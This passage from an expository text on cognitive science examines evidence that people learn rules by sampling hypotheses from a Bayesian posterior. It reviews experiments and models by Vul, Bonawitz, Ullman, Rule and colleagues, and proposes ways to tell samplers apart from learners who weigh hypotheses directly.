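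But different kinds of learner can produce the same proportions. Suppose only two rules fit, with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%, and they disagree about all seven new objects. If each person samples one rule and sticks to it, 70% of people will follow the first rule on every object. If each person instead samples a new rule for every object, 70% of the answers will still follow the first rule, but only about 8% of people will follow it all seven times.

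Goodman and colleagues therefore looked at the answer patterns of more than 100 individuals in a 1994 experiment by Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley. People's answers were much more consistent from one object to the next than they would be if people judged each object independently, even allowing for random slips. Each person seemed to use one or a few rules, and the rules appeared across the group roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

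This is good evidence against people weighing all the rules afresh for each object, but weaker evidence that they sample, because people may differ in lasting ways. Someone who pays more attention to colour than to size could have a mental language in which "red" is shorter than "small". If everyone chose the simplest rule in their own language, each person would be consistent, but the group would still be divided.

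The same doubt applies to a 2006 study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times. The spread of answers also matched the posterior distribution. If everyone had calculated the best estimate, their answers would all have been close to it. But people who each remembered only two or three cakes could also have produced this spread, without sampling from a full distribution in their heads.

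### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues argue that one sample is often enough for a decision, in reply to some psychologists who have concluded that people who rely on one or two samples aren't doing Bayesian inference. If someone has to choose between two actions, and the first is right with probability p, they do best by picking the more likely action. Someone who doesn't know p but draws one sample picks the first action with probability p, and so is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every value of p is equally common, people who know p are right 75% of the time, and people who draw one sample are right 67% of the time. Taking the majority of three samples raises this only to 70%.

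Samples also take time. Suppose that drawing a sample takes one second, acting on a decision takes five, and a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. In ten minutes, someone who draws one sample per decision makes 100 decisions and gains 33 points on average. Someone who draws three makes 75 decisions and gains 30. Vul and colleagues find that with these payoffs, drawing one sample is best until acting on a decision takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

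If people draw samples, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this with 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples behind each choice from how often people chose the likelier outcome. The estimates were higher in studies where better choices earned more money (a correlation of 0.61). But the studies differed in many other ways, and people would show the same trend if they simply concentrated harder when they could win more money.

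The argument also applies only if the learner can get an exact sample from the posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one may take many steps of calculation. A learner who guesses and checks can need an enormous number of guesses to get even one sample. So the argument can explain why people stop after one sample, but not how they get that sample in a reasonable time.

### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

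A learner who has sampled a hypothesis doesn't always have to sample again when new data arrive. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner who keeps a hypothesis while it fits the data and draws another from the updated posterior when it doesn't.

Across a large group, this makes the share of learners holding each rule match the rule's posterior probability. On the four-program machine, a quarter of learners start with the alternating rule. After 0101, three-eighths of all learners hold a rule that still fits, and they keep it. The other five-eighths draw again, and two-thirds of them get the alternating rule. Its total share is 1/4 + 5/8 × 2/3 = 2/3, its posterior probability. The share would be the same if everyone had drawn again, so researchers have to follow individual learners to tell the two methods apart.

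Bonawitz and colleagues tested 37 four- and five-year-olds and 60 adults. Participants guessed which red and yellow blocks would light up when two of them touched. There were 16 possible sets of answers. Participants then saw a red block touch a yellow one, which ruled out 12 of the 16, and guessed again. The proportion of people who gave each set of answers afterwards closely matched its posterior probability, with correlations of 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults.

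| | First guess still fitted | Changed it anyway | Expected if everyone drew again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 15 | 2 | 42% |
| Adults | 20 | 3 | 62% |

People changed their guesses much less often than if they had sampled a new hypothesis each time. However, a learner who ranks all the hypotheses and holds the best one also has no reason to change when the evidence rules out only other hypotheses. So the experiment is evidence against resampling each time, but it can't distinguish someone who keeps a sampled hypothesis from someone with a fixed personal ranking.

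In a second experiment, the evidence made hypotheses more or less likely without ruling any out. Red blocks turned on a toy five times in six, green blocks three times in six, and blue blocks once in six. Participants guessed the missing colour of a white block, then guessed again after each of four trials in which the block either turned on the toy or failed to. In this version, the learner keeps a hypothesis with a probability equal to that of the latest result under that hypothesis. For example, a learner who had guessed red and saw the block fail would keep red with probability 1/6, and otherwise draw a colour from the posterior, which could be red again.

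Adults' changes of mind fitted this pattern well, with a correlation of 0.81. The 40 preschoolers' sequences of guesses were about 500 million times as probable under fresh draws as under the other method, although neither method predicted their changes of mind very well. The experimenters told the children before each guess that they could keep or change their answer, so the children probably didn't change just because they were asked again.

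These results don't show that people prefer simple hypotheses. Bonawitz and colleagues estimated the prior from participants' first guesses rather than from the length of an expression for each hypothesis, and in the first experiment the children slightly favoured hypotheses in which more blocks lit up. People could sample from a prior that has little to do with simplicity, and they could also prefer simple rules without sampling.

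### Changing part of a hypothesis

Drawing a new hypothesis at random is easy with three colours or 16 sets of answers, but a mental language contains far too many expressions for this to work. In 2010, Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum proposed that people instead make small random changes to the hypothesis they already hold, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo.

If people stop after only a few changes, their first guess will affect their answer. Suppose that the posterior gives one rule 80% and its rival 20%, that everyone starts with the rival, and that each step has a one in ten chance of replacing the current rule with an independent draw from the posterior. After five steps, 59% of people haven't redrawn, and only 33% of the whole group hold the more probable rule. After 50 steps, nearly 80% do. Early examples determine where people start, so the order of the examples could affect what hurried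 learners conclude, whereas with exact sampling it makes no difference to the final proportions.

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of search with people on much harder rules. They asked 389 people to learn rules from a set of 100, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats every number, so that 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Another outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. On each of 11 trials, people saw a list, typed their prediction and then saw the correct answer. For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half of the learners had learned the rule within eight trials. Most of those who reported their programming experience had none.

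Two computer models that repeatedly revise a program matched typical human performance when they had 500,000 search steps per trial. Two models that list programs systematically did no better than the weakest quarter of people, and neither did a neural network that draws programs independently based on the examples. Codex, a larger network that also draws independently, did about as well as that quarter. These results favour revision over independent draws, but the models also differ in training and design.

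The better of the two successful models, by Rule and colleagues, can also search over operations that transform programs. One operation stores the examples, and another compares stored cases and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. Comparing "1 gives 1, 1" and "3 gives 3, 3" this way produces "x gives x, x" in one step. The model's prior penalises both long final programs and long lists of operations used to produce them, and removing either penalty made the model much worse.

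These operations make the search short enough to be plausible for a person. People typically took about 15 seconds to answer, and a quarter took nearly 30 seconds or more. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per step, 30 seconds allows 3,000 to 6,000 steps, but at half a second to a second per step it allows only 30 to 60. With 5,000 steps per trial, the model still learned at least 84% as many rules as with 500,000, and even with 20 steps its performance stayed within the human range. The other successful model did much worse with 5,000 steps.

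But Rule and colleagues chose most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning their model can do, and they supplied its operations by hand. The model never gave a correct answer for 12 rules that involve repeating a process along a list. These include adding up the numbers and reversing their order, which people get right more than half the time. The comparison supports the idea that people take structure directly from the examples, but it doesn't show which operations they use or where they learned them.

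### Separating samplers from direct weighers

A learner who samples rules is more likely to end up with a simple one because simple rules are more likely to be drawn. A learner who weighs rules directly compares those that fit and picks the one that best balances simplicity and accuracy. If everyone shared the same mental language and weighed the rules without error, learners of the second kind would all pick the same rule, and the variety in people's answers would show that people don't learn this way.

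Real weighers would make errors, however, and certain errors would make their choices look exactly like sampling. Suppose that someone scores each rule by the logarithm of its posterior probability, adds a random error to each score, and picks the rule with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, they will pick each rule with exactly its posterior probability. We then can't distinguish them from a sampler by their choices on a single problem, however many we record. Raising the stakes doesn't help us distinguish them either, because a weigher who makes smaller errors and a sampler who takes more draws both choose the most probable rule more often.

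Researchers could at least test whether people have fixed personal rankings by giving the same person the same problem several times, with the features disguised. Someone with a fixed ranking would keep choosing the same rule, while a sampler would sometimes choose others. Vul and colleagues cite studies in which one person's repeated guesses had independent errors, as separate samples would. But those studies asked about obscure facts and briefly shown objects, not rules learned from examples.

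Another test could compare rules whose shortest expressions are equally long but differ in number. In the grammar with fair coin flips, "red, or small and round and plain" and "(red and small) or (round and plain)" each take 21 flips. Reordering the parts gives 12 expressions of that length for the first rule and eight for the second. If both rules fitted the data equally well, a sampler would choose the first about 1.5 times as often as the second, while someone who looked only for the shortest expression would have no preference. The test works only if people's mental language treats different orders as different expressions, which would itself need evidence.

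How long people take to find a rule might also help show whether they guess and check. In guess and check, the relative odds of drawing each rule that fits are the same on every draw, so people who end up with a long rule should need no more draws on average than people who end up with a short one. Someone who tried rules in order of length would reach the long ones later. But long rules also take longer to check and write down, and a learner who built them up by small changes would also reach them slowly. If people with longer rules took longer, that would count against blind guess and check but wouldn't show that they weigh simplicity directly.
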